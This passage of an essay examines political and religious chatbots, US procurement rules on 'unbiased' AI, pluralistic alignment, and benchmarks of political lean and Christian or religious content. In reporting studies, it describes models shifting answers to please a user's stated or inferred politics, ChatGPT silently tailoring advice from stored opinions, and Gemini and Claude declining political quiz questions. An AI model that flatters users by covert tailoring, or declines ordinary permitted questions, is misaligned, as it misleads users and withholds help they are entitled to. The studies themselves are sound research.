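That is a good reply to a maker who claims to have aligned AI with the truth, but it is weaker against one who only claims to present a tradition accurately. It also isn't a reason to prefer a shared chatbot, because a general-purpose chatbot's cautious, balanced manner comes from training and instructions, just as a conservative chatbot's conservatism does.

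He also objects that users need more than agreement. If he wants something that agrees with him, he writes, he already owns a mirror. He says he needs instruments that help him find out when he is wrong, and he thinks no "tribe" will ever build him one. He says people used to call this education, and also discipleship.

Discipleship is an awkward example for him, because Christians have usually practised it inside a church that corrects its members by its own standard. A Catholic chatbot that tells a Catholic he must forgive his brother does something similar. But it is ill-suited to helping him find out whether his church is mistaken. A Catholic who doubts the teaching on contraception needs to hear the best arguments from outside, and so does a conservative who wonders whether tax cuts pay for themselves. A maker who promises to give a community's own answers has little reason to present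 those arguments well.

In 2023, David Rozado warned that political chatbots would deepen polarisation. Hardly anyone had used one at the time, so his warning was a forecast, but he took it seriously enough to help build an alternative.

### Three answers to every question

Steve McIntosh, who runs a think tank called the Institute for Cultural Evolution, read about RightWingGPT and proposed that he and Rozado work together. They built DepolarizingGPT, a chatbot for political questions that gives three replies to every prompt: one left-wing, one right-wing, and one they call "integrating". Each reply comes from a separately fine-tuned model. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh say they want to move people beyond echo chambers and make them less inclined to vilify the other side.

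McIntosh told Fox News that bias always exists, so it is better to show people a responsible right position, a responsible left position and an integrated one than to pretend there is no bias. Torba agrees that bias always exists but draws the opposite conclusion.

Rozado and McIntosh hope that the model's best integrating replies will reach a "higher ground" beyond left and right, rather than a compromise between them, though they admit that some replies fall short. McIntosh's institute divides Americans into progressive, modernist and traditional worldviews, and looks for "win-win-win" policies that draw on the values of all three. Its founders believe that American politics can grow out of its present conflicts in this way.

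The integrating reply looks like a position of its own, because the texts behind it express the philosophy of McIntosh's institute, one small school of thought. What that position is remains open to dispute. Rozado presented the model at a conference in March 2025, and the Hoover Institution's account of the conference calls the model's answers centrist, although its makers say they want to transcend centrism.

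If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, an integrating reply might propose legal abortion in early pregnancy, limits later on, and generous support for mothers. Many people favour something like this, and it may be good policy. But a user who believes that abortion kills a child would reject it, and so would one who believes that any limit violates a woman's rights. Calling the compromise a higher ground implies that both users' views are less mature. Rozado and McIntosh could fix this by labelling the reply as the view of the institute that made DepolarizingGPT, so that the chatbot would offer three declared positions.

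Choosing the left and right texts also took judgement. Rozado told Fox News that he and McIntosh had avoided sources with "deranged viewpoints" and automated the process so that they weren't simply picking and choosing what the models learned. But someone has to decide what counts as deranged before software can filter it out. The format also leaves people out. A Catholic who opposes abortion, the death penalty and welfare cuts might not recognise himself in either the left-wing or the right-wing reply.

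Users of this format have to read three answers and take the unwelcome one seriously, which is more work than using an ordinary chatbot. Rozado and McIntosh report no measurements of whether people do this or think better of their opponents afterwards.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Other people want a chatbot that takes no side, and the US government has tried to get one through its purchasing rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images, and a model that said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

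Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means being nonpartisan and not manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order applies to what the government buys, so GIPPR and Acutis AI remain free to sell to the public. A large exception lets developers build partisan judgements into a model's answers if the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them, and vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such things as the system prompt. The makers of political chatbots defend an open slant on similar grounds. GIPPR might fit the exception even though it is partisan. Arya would fail the truth-seeking principle on the question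 of who won the 2020 election. If officials apply the rule evenly, it also covers Grok, unless xAI discloses its edits to Grok's answers.

The order's examples of ideology include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, but no conservative ideas. These examples also create a conflict between the two principles. Researchers can test whether employers treat identical applications differently depending on the applicant's race, and a truthful answer to a question about hiring might have to report that they do. A vendor could reasonably worry that an official would call this answer ideological.

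In December 2025 White House budget director Russell Vought issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. He repeated the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum they must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

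The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, then spent months on a standard contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

| Version | What the contractor must do | Wording on ideology |
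|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Names DEI as a prohibited dogma |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that the system follows the principles | Prohibits "ideological dogma" in general |
| Final clause, effective 19 October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity | Drops the ban on partisan judgements, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

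The final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, so formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

While GSA was softening its language, the Pentagon put the principles into its own contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition officials a memo about them in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, compliance is mandatory, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer appears to break the rules. A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to meet different standards of neutrality.

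The government may be able to require neutrality only in the AI models it buys. At the Hoover conference, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh said that a law requiring all AI models to be neutral would probably violate the First Amendment.

### Testing for even-handedness

A neutrality rule needs a test, and Vought's memo suggests using pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare their length, quality and confidence. ChatGPT's critics did this less systematically in 2023 with poems about Biden and Trump.

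A model could do well on such a test and still lean one way. It might write two equally good essays on request, yet mention only the arguments for a higher minimum wage when a user asks what the government should do about poverty. It could also pass by refusing to write either essay, which protects the company from accusations of bias but teaches the user nothing. In late 2025, Brookings found that Gemini declined all the questions on two political quizzes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined too, and sometimes picked an option but said the choice was arbitrary.

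OpenAI and Anthropic had each developed their own tests by then. OpenAI's test uses 500 prompts instead of political quizzes, which the company considers a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot. Brookings agrees with that criticism but objects that OpenAI says little about how it wrote the prompts and gives outsiders no way to repeat the test. It makes the same general complaint about Anthropic's test, in less detail. Brookings wants a shared industry standard that outside evaluators can apply, so that companies don't grade their own neutrality. It rejects the White House's demands as firmly as it rejects separate conservative models, and it considers complete neutrality impossible.

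Users also disagree about which answers are neutral. The political scientist Sean Westwood told the Hoover conference that neutrality is "a moving target" and presented evidence that people's judgements of a model's slant depend on their own ideology and on the topic. A company could therefore pass its own neutrality test without convincing the conservatives it hopes to win back.

### Three kinds of pluralism

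Some researchers want a single model that can represent many values, rather than one that has none. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this, which differ in how the model would answer a question such as "Should shops close on Sundays?"

**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. On Sunday closing, the model would present the workers' need for a common day off, the Christian duty to keep the day holy, the shopkeeper's freedom to trade, and the convenience of customers who work all week. DepolarizingGPT is a limited version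 of this because its number of viewpoints is fixed in advance.

**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. Given a question and an attribute such as "Catholic", the model must produce an answer that is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. Asked for a Catholic view of Sunday closing, it would defend Sunday as a time for worship, rest and family. This proposal competes most directly with branded chatbots, because a Catholic, a Muslim and a socialist could all get what they want from one product. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting a model to particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism.

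The hard part of serving every side with one chatbot is representing each view accurately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models: Objectives, Human References, and Preference Representations* (2026) points out that a model can change its answer on request and still misrepresent the requested view. The economist persona that Graham and colleagues tested is one example. Sorensen and colleagues add that a broad attribute can hide differences among the people it describes. "Catholic", for example, covers both a banker who wants lower taxes and a nun who campaigns against nuclear weapons.

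**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. In symbols:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the chosen population. The left side is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the right side is the probability that a person from the population does. If 60% of a town's residents want shops to close on Sundays, the model should give that answer in about 60 of 100 separate conversations.

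A chatbot that gives each answer as often as people in some population do is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for it. It would serve an ordinary user badly, since she would get one answer at random and might take it for advice. Popular but harmful opinions would also come up often. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match. Their early experiments suggest that the usual training makes a chatbot match the spread of answers in a population less closely.

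A shared chatbot could combine two of these approaches by presenting a range of answers unless the user requests one perspective. It would have to describe many traditions well enough to satisfy their members, which is a much larger job than Longbeard took on with Magisterium AI.

### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could draw up the list by surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling people on which groups are reasonable, dropping any answer with too little support. This is more open than leaving the decision to a company's staff, but someone still has to choose the population and the cut-off. If the cut-off were 5% of Americans, the list of answers to a question about blood transfusions would probably leave out the view of Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. A small faith has good reason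 to build its own chatbot if the shared one works like this.

A low cut-off can instead produce false balance, where a model presents a fringe claim and a well-supported one as equals. Sorensen and colleagues propose showing how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that the language models of 2024 did this badly. They also set aside questions with a correct answer that someone can verify conclusively or that nearly everyone accepts. Who won the 2020 election is one such question, no matter how many people dispute the result.

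Even then, whoever runs the chatbot must be willing to treat the question as settled. The America.gov chatbot corrected Trump on it at first, then began avoiding some political questions. Such silence helps whoever made the false claim, even if a company or government calls it neutral.

Purchasing officials have the same power under GSA's clause. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". She worries that an official could call a view ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. Conservatives have as much reason to worry as progressives, because a later administration could apply the same words to traditional teaching on marriage. Quinn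 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

Users could make controversial decisions instead of a company's executives. At the Hoover conference, Alice Siu and Bailey Flanigan described work that recruits users to do this on behalf of technology companies. A panel of users would have a better claim than executives to speak for the public, but if it decided by majority vote, small communities would still lose.

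### A shared chatbot that guesses its user's politics

A shared chatbot may also adapt to each user without telling them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied how ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, responds to users whose politics it can infer. They invented a Republican and a Democratic user and gave ChatGPT each user's opinions on guns, abortion, DEI programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They either typed the opinions into its settings as custom instructions or discussed them until its memory feature stored them. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. For comparison, they put the same questions to a ChatGPT account with no stored opinions.

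The answers differed most on questions about priorities. When asked for three things that would improve America, ChatGPT recommended border security, school choice and term limits for Congress to the Republican user with custom instructions. Its recommendations to the Democratic one included electoral reform and clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, it again recommended secure borders to the Republican, along with church programmes. Neither user had mentioned immigration.

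On other questions, ChatGPT hardly adapted. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found no link between the user's politics and the news stories ChatGPT chose, and it gave both users similar accounts of how climate change affects the world.

This study is small, with one answer for most combinations of user and question, and ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers also measured the overlap in distinct words between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Republican's two sets of answers, one from custom instructions and one from memory, had an average overlap of 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. The word overlap therefore doesn't show a consistent Republican style, and the evidence for adaptation comes mainly from reading what the answers recommended.

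ChatGPT also adapted to the two users unevenly. It stored the Democrat's support for DEI programmes in its memory the first time she mentioned it, after a longer discussion of abortion. When the Republican opposed them, ChatGPT argued back and had still not stored that view after 20 prompts, so the researchers had to tell it to remember. With one account per user, this difference could be chance. If it is typical, a progressive would get a chatbot fitted to her views with less effort than a conservative would.

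A shared chatbot that behaves this way works partly like a branded chatbot for each user, but isn't labelled as one. The Republican who asks how to improve the world gets a conservative programme, much as he might from GIPPR, but he may think everyone gets the same answer. He has to type in custom instructions himself, and he can inspect or delete what the memory feature has saved. But neither feature shows him when his views on guns and abortion have affected an answer. A notice beside the answer would, and so would a button that asked the same question again without his stored opinions. Without either, the shared chatbot could become Petri's mirror, which it was supposed to replace.

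### How branded makers can reply

Makers of branded chatbots can object that a shared one puts too much power in a few hands. Several participants in the Hoover conference expected a market of models with different political values, and suggested that companies could show users a menu of them with each model's measured slant. They conceded that this could create echo chambers, but preferred it to a few companies imposing their political beliefs on everyone. Eric Hartford also claims that every interest group deserves its own model. The objection is convincing against a single chatbot that one company controls, but less so against an open-weight model that can take on many outlooks, because anyone could run a copy and change it.

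Religious makers can also reply, following Gloo's argument about digital catechesis, that a chatbot that lists Christian forgiveness beside three secular ways of coping teaches users over time that faith is one option among several. Parents who choose Acutis AI may want their child to understand the Catholic answer before comparing it with others, and religious schools work on the same principle. This argument is reasonable for raising a child in a faith but weaker for giving an adult a single viewpoint on how to vote.

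They can also ask who would check the shared chatbot's account of their faith. Longbeard employs people to collect and rank Church documents, but the maker of a general chatbot has thousands of traditions to cover and no special reason to get any one of them right.

One design would let communities do some of that work inside a shared system. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with smaller models that each represent a community, and another model combines their outputs into one answer. A church could in principle build and check its own model, and its members would still see what other communities think. But the combining model would decide how much space each community gets, so the dispute over which views are reasonable would become a dispute over how that model behaves. The paper instead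 trains one small model to produce several perspectives by itself, which removes the combining step but leaves a church no separate model to check.

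## Whether chatbots really differ in their values

Makers of chatbots for a political or religious community claim that general-purpose chatbots lean away from that community's values, and that their own products answer differently. Researchers have tested the first claim many times for politics and more recently for religion. Far fewer have tested the second, although it matters more to someone choosing a product.

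### The political lean of general-purpose chatbots

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, repeating each test ten times per chatbot. On the Political Compass Test, where both scores run from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged 3.7 points left of centre on economics and 4.2 points towards the libertarian end on social questions. Most of the other tests also placed them on the left, but the Nolan Test put most of them in the centre.

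About 11% of the chatbots' replies were unusable, but for GPT-4 it was 33%, mostly because it often claimed to have no political preferences. Rozado repeated each question up to ten times until he got an answer he could score, so his results leave out refusals that an ordinary user would have seen. For the five base models, whose results he treated as inconclusive, 42% of replies were unusable. Rozado's sorting software agreed with his own reading of a sample of their replies only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chatbots.

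People rarely ask a chatbot to pick from a list of opinions, so Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three political orientation tests with measures of what models write freely. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants". He then counted how often the models used each kind in thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He also had another model label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how warmly each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

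Every chatbot's phrases were closer to the Democrats', and the other measures gave the same result. The phrase count also works reasonably well on journalism, where it correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' bias across a million articles from 48 news outlets.

Rozado used LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, which he had fine-tuned on partisan writing, as reference points. They were the most slanted models in the study, each in the direction he intended. This suggests that his measures can detect a strong slant, and that ordinary chatbots have a milder one. But RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that phrases Democrats favor, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, the phrase count makes every model look a little more left-wing than it is.

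Newer models lean the same way. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. Each model was closer to the Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divide the parties most. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI, gave leading models 2,500 political statements in 2025. All the models scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 nearest to neutral.

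The makers of conservative chatbots are therefore right that mainstream chatbots lean left, at least when someone asks them political questions without any introduction.

### How far to trust a political score

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test, so its quirks affect much of the evidence. The scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's 62 statements and analysing the scores. Eighteen of the statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, affects neither.

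A program that answers at random will average out at the centre, though by their figures a single attempt will typically miss it by a point or two. Rozado measured an average of 3.7 points across 24 chatbots, with ten attempts each, which is too large for chance to explain. But a model that scores near the centre may be moderate, or its answers may have little to do with what the statements mean. Debevc and colleagues warn that the latter may be true of the smallest models they tested. It may also be true of Gemma 1.1 2b, a Google model with only about two billion parameters, which Rozado's 2025 ranking rated the least biased of 20 chatbots.

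Debevc and colleagues also gave the test to eight open-weight models in 14 languages, with hundreds of combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models were left-leaning and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly affected the scores. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before choosing an option also changed them. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models with several paraphrases of each question, because a model whose answer flips when the question is reworded may have no stable lean on that subject.

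The Political Compass test has also changed little since 2001, and its centre may not match the views of an average voter today, so a chatbot could score left of centre and still be close to public opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison with real Democrats and Republicans avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of a lean than another Political Compass score.

Other researchers ask users which answers look slanted to them. At the Hoover conference, Sean Westwood presented evidence that these judgements depend on the user's own ideology and on the topic. Perceived slant matters to a company that wants both parties to trust its product, but it doesn't show whether the answers are wrong. Many readers may see an answer that says human activity is warming the planet as left-leaning, and one that says rent control can reduce the supply of rented housing as right-leaning, but both claims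 have good evidence behind them. Orientation tests can't detect errors either, because most of their questions ask for opinions.

### When the asker names a party

Törnberg and Schimmel then varied who was asking. They took the 500 Pew questions with the largest party gaps and introduced them with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without the introduction, the six models were closer to the Democrats on 70% to 77% of these questions. With it, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. An introduction from a "progressive Democrat" had a smaller effect, raising the share to between 85% and 93%. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative introduction moved every model except GPT-4o to the right of centre.

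By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, partly because models already on the left have less room to move further left. They also think the usual test questions make models respond as if a left-leaning academic were asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which answer that person wanted to hear.

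The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. They also found that an introduction from a university AI researcher hardly changed the answers. This fits their theory, but it would also happen if only introductions with political content had an effect. The explanation remains uncertain, but the shift is large and appeared in all six models.

Truth Search scored left of centre on both tests that Brookings gave it, while most general-purpose models moved right of centre once a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. These results make the conservative brand look less distinctive. Nobody has compared the two on the same questions, but a conservative who introduced themselves in one sentence might well get more conservative answers from ChatGPT than from Truth Search. However, ChatGPT's answers would depend more on that sentence than on any fixed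 outlook, and GIPPR's makers can fairly say that their chatbot's outlook is meant to stay the same whoever is asking.

### Whether the right-leaning chatbots answer as promised

Brookings found Gab's chatbot Arya conservative, while the Washington Post found it left-leaning, perhaps because they used different methods. Brookings used orientation tests, in which a chatbot picks an option, while the Post examined the arguments in its answers. *Framing the Narrative* found that the options a model picks and the answers it writes often lean in different political directions. Gab may also have changed Arya between the two tests.

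Results for Grok are just as inconsistent. Rozado ranked an early version, Grok Beta, as the second least biased of his 20 chatbots, though still moderately left-leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average could easily be due to chance. In the Post's test, Grok leaned left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used Grok as one of its judges, describes the evidence on Grok's political lean as mixed.

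These tests can't show whether Grok moved to the right, because they applied different methods to different versions. The New York Times' comparison of successive system prompts is better evidence of a shift, but it leaves out any changes xAI made in training new models. A full history of Grok's politics would require asking each model the same questions when xAI released it.

### Gloo's Christian benchmark

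For religion, the most detailed figures come from Gloo. In December 2025 its researchers, Skytland and colleagues, put 807 questions to 20 models. About 43% of the questions had a correct answer, and the rest were open-ended. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 100 in seven areas of life, using two rubrics with the same structure. The general rubric gives higher scores to advice that supports human well-being in terms that people of many outlooks could accept. The Christian rubric measures whether the advice fits a Christian account of the same area, in which money, for example, is something God entrusts to people for the service of others. Language models acting as experts graded the open-ended answers.

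| Area | Christian rubric | General rubric | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Happiness | 61 | 82 | 21 |
| Meaning | 55 | 74 | 19 |
| Finances | 67 | 83 | 16 |
| Relationships | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| Character | 56 | 66 | 10 |
| Health | 75 | 80 | 5 |

The average overall score fell from 78 to 61, and every model lost at least 10 points. Gloo combines scores with a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one area is weak. The geometric mean explains little of the drop, because an ordinary average of the seven Christian scores is only 62.

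The models lost the most points on open-ended advice and few on questions with a correct answer. Skytland and colleagues attribute the losses on advice to procedural secularism, the habit of avoiding theological commitments in favour of personal autonomy and therapeutic language.

### What a drop of 17 points means

In one of the paper's examples of scoring under the Christian rubric, a user writes that a close friend has hurt them deeply and that they are struggling to forgive. The typical answer describes forgiveness as a way to heal and suggests keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and allowing time. The higher-scoring answer quotes the Letter to the Ephesians and suggests prayer and talking to a trusted pastor or counsellor. According to the paper, an answer can score well without quoting scripture, but the paper also lists "no reference to Scripture" among the typical answer's faults.

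The user in this example didn't mention religion, so the chatbot has no way to tell what she believes. The second answer may help her more if she is a Christian, but if she is a Hindu or an atheist, it is presumptuous and the first is better. The 17-point drop therefore shows that general-purpose models don't volunteer Christian advice to strangers, not that they can't give it. Skytland and colleagues accept that models can write in a Christian voice when asked, and they leave open whether an instruction to respond from a Christian perspective would raise the scores.

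The drop also doesn't establish that the models' own outlook is secular. A model that avoids commitments would probably score lower on any rubric that requires explicit commitment to one tradition. Researchers could check this with a secular humanist rubric that requires equally explicit grounding, for instance in human reason and dignity. If scores again fell by about 17 points, the models would be noncommittal rather than secular. If they hardly fell, Gloo's diagnosis would look much stronger. Skytland and colleagues propose benchmarks for other traditions as future work.

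The size of the drop is also a poor way to compare models. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 had the largest drops, at 22 points, but they also had the highest general scores, and their Christian score of 63 was above average. Meta's smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the smallest drop and the lowest Christian score, 41.

Gloo sells Christian AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also wrote the scoring criteria, so it should be able to build a model that scores well on them. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) says that in December only one model scored higher on the Christian rubric than on the general one, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with Gloo's own guardrails. The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* reports that Pat Gelsinger, who leads Gloo, said none of the models tested came close to the company's flagship.

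Outsiders can't easily check the grading either. Gloo hasn't published the full set of questions or the raw answers, though it may share some material with qualified researchers. It checked the reliability of the scores with two judges, both OpenAI models.

### The June results

Gloo repeated the exercise in June 2026 with 36 models. Faith again had the steepest fall, at 30 points. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 had the highest Christian scores, at 78, only 4 points below their general scores. The average gap between the rubrics had narrowed, but Gloo warns against treating this as progress. It thinks the most likely explanation is that the list of models changed, since most of the December models were no longer available.

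Some scores changed so much that they cast doubt on the rankings. GPT-5.2's Christian score rose from 66 in the December table to 78 six months later, while its general score moved by only a point. Gloo doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.1's accuracy on factual questions about character fell from 87% to 38% in the Christian test, with a similar fall in the general one.

GPT OSS 120B also improved, and the scores for several of its answers on faith rose from 0 to the 70s or 80s. The model is open-weight and its published parameters don't change between tests, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as chance, the way a host ran the model, or the judges. Gloo notes that the OpenAI models it uses as judges may have changed.

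The choice of judges may also have affected the ranking. The smallest gaps between the two rubrics were mostly in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, while five of the six largest were in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models may give answers that suit Christians better, or the judges may prefer answers that resemble their own. Human graders or judges from other companies could help settle this. The large fall in the faith scores is better supported than any ranking, because it appeared both times, with different sets of models.

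### Everyday questions and conversion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, used a much less demanding test in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as whether it's all right to lie to friends. An answer earned full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and even meditation counted. Models mentioned religion more often in response to questions about death or the meaning of life than to questions about grief, marriage or addiction.

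The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they expected religion to appear in answers to such questions. Axios gives figures for three topics.

| Topic | People who expected religion | Answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where the models differed most from people's expectations, so the benchmark concentrates on the models' worst cases and can't show how often they leave religion out in general. The survey also asked what people expected to see, which may differ from what they would find helpful. On personal ethics, fewer than half of respondents expected an answer to mention religion at all, although Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*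 (2026) says most people expect it in answers to ethics questions.

Even so, the study found that religion is largely missing from chatbots' ordinary advice, which supports part of Gloo's claim without using a Christian rubric. The four universities have religious commitments of their own, but the low bar leaves little room for them to affect the scoring. Wingate and colleagues suspect that nobody planned the omission, and they don't treat it as hostility. They found almost nothing about religion in the documents that set out how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should behave.

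*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), by the same group, found that models don't treat all faiths alike. The researchers posed as someone considering a move from one religion to another, then the reverse, and compared how encouraging the replies were. Nearly every model was more positive about conversion to Catholicism and more negative about conversion to the Jehovah's Witnesses. Baylor University reports that models from Anthropic and Meta showed the least asymmetry and Grok the most. Grok strongly favoured Catholics and Protestants and was negative about Baha'is and Hindus.

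Baylor University's announcement calls these differences biases, but the paper doesn't judge whether they are. It notes that religions differ in their openness to newcomers and in what they require of members. A chatbot might reasonably warn someone that a faith makes heavy demands on its members. Whether or not the differences are biases, "secular" is an incomplete description of models that encourage conversion to one faith more than another.

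### When a Chinese model comes first

In Gloo's December test, Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got the highest Christian score, 70. DeepSeek-R1, from another Chinese company, came sixth. Neither model is branded as religious.

DeepSeek R1 also came first in a test with human graders, the *AI Christian Benchmark* from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organisation. The organisation put seven common questions, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?", to seven chatbots without saying who was asking, and seven Christian scholars marked the answers. A score of 65 meant broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share, and a score of 80 meant agreement with the organisation's own Protestant emphasis. Perplexity finished just behind DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama came last.

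This test also grades answers by a standard that the question doesn't mention. When someone asks who Jesus is, GPT-4o describes Christian, Muslim, historical and other views. The Gospel Coalition marks GPT-4o down for this "all sides" approach, though a Muslim user might not. But the test's questions are about Christianity, so a Christian answer is less presumptuous than in Gloo's example about forgiveness. The Gospel Coalition also recommends that chatbots treat every faith the same way, by answering a question about a religion as its followers would and then offering other perspectives.

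Web search and answer length could explain why similar models scored so differently, though The Gospel Coalition concludes that only the companies' decisions during later training can. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, and Llama's answers were only a third as long as the others', which gave it less room to explain any doctrine.

The results count against Vice President Vance's suggestion that a model's answers simply reflect its makers' beliefs. The Chinese government allows only approved churches to operate, and Alibaba is unlikely to have set out to train a Christian chatbot. Qwen3 probably learned its Christian ideas from the enormous amount of Christian writing in its training text. These tests suggest that a user who wants Christian content may do better with Alibaba's unbranded model than with one from California.

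But the tests don't show that Chinese models in general suit believers. Another DeepSeek model, v3.2, scored 61, the December average. By June, Qwen3's score had fallen and OpenAI's models scored highest. The Star also reports that Gloo builds its own Christian models on DeepSeek, so those models differ from DeepSeek only in what Gloo adds.

### A faith chatbot against a general one with instructions

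Measuring what a brand adds would require comparing a faith chatbot with a general-purpose one instructed to answer from the same faith. No independent test appears to have done this. Gloo's benchmark leaves out the instruction. The Gospel Coalition says every chatbot it tested could score 100 if told which creed to follow, but it gives no results to support this.

The closest comparison is *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), which tested an Islamic assistant called Ansari against seven general-purpose models. Ansari adds retrieval and its own instructions to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and plain Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the seven. The test used 140 moral dilemmas drawn from a medieval collection of Quranic verses and sayings of the Prophet. After the chatbot gave its advice, the user pushed back, for example by insisting or appealing to its sympathy. Two other models then scored the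 advice from −1, for harmful company, to 1, for counsel "in the Prophet's manner".

Each model answered the dilemmas first with no information about the user, then after being told that the user was a practising Muslim, and then with a one-page guide to good companionship as well. The table shows the scores after the user pushed back.

| System | No information | User is a Muslim | With the guide |
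|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

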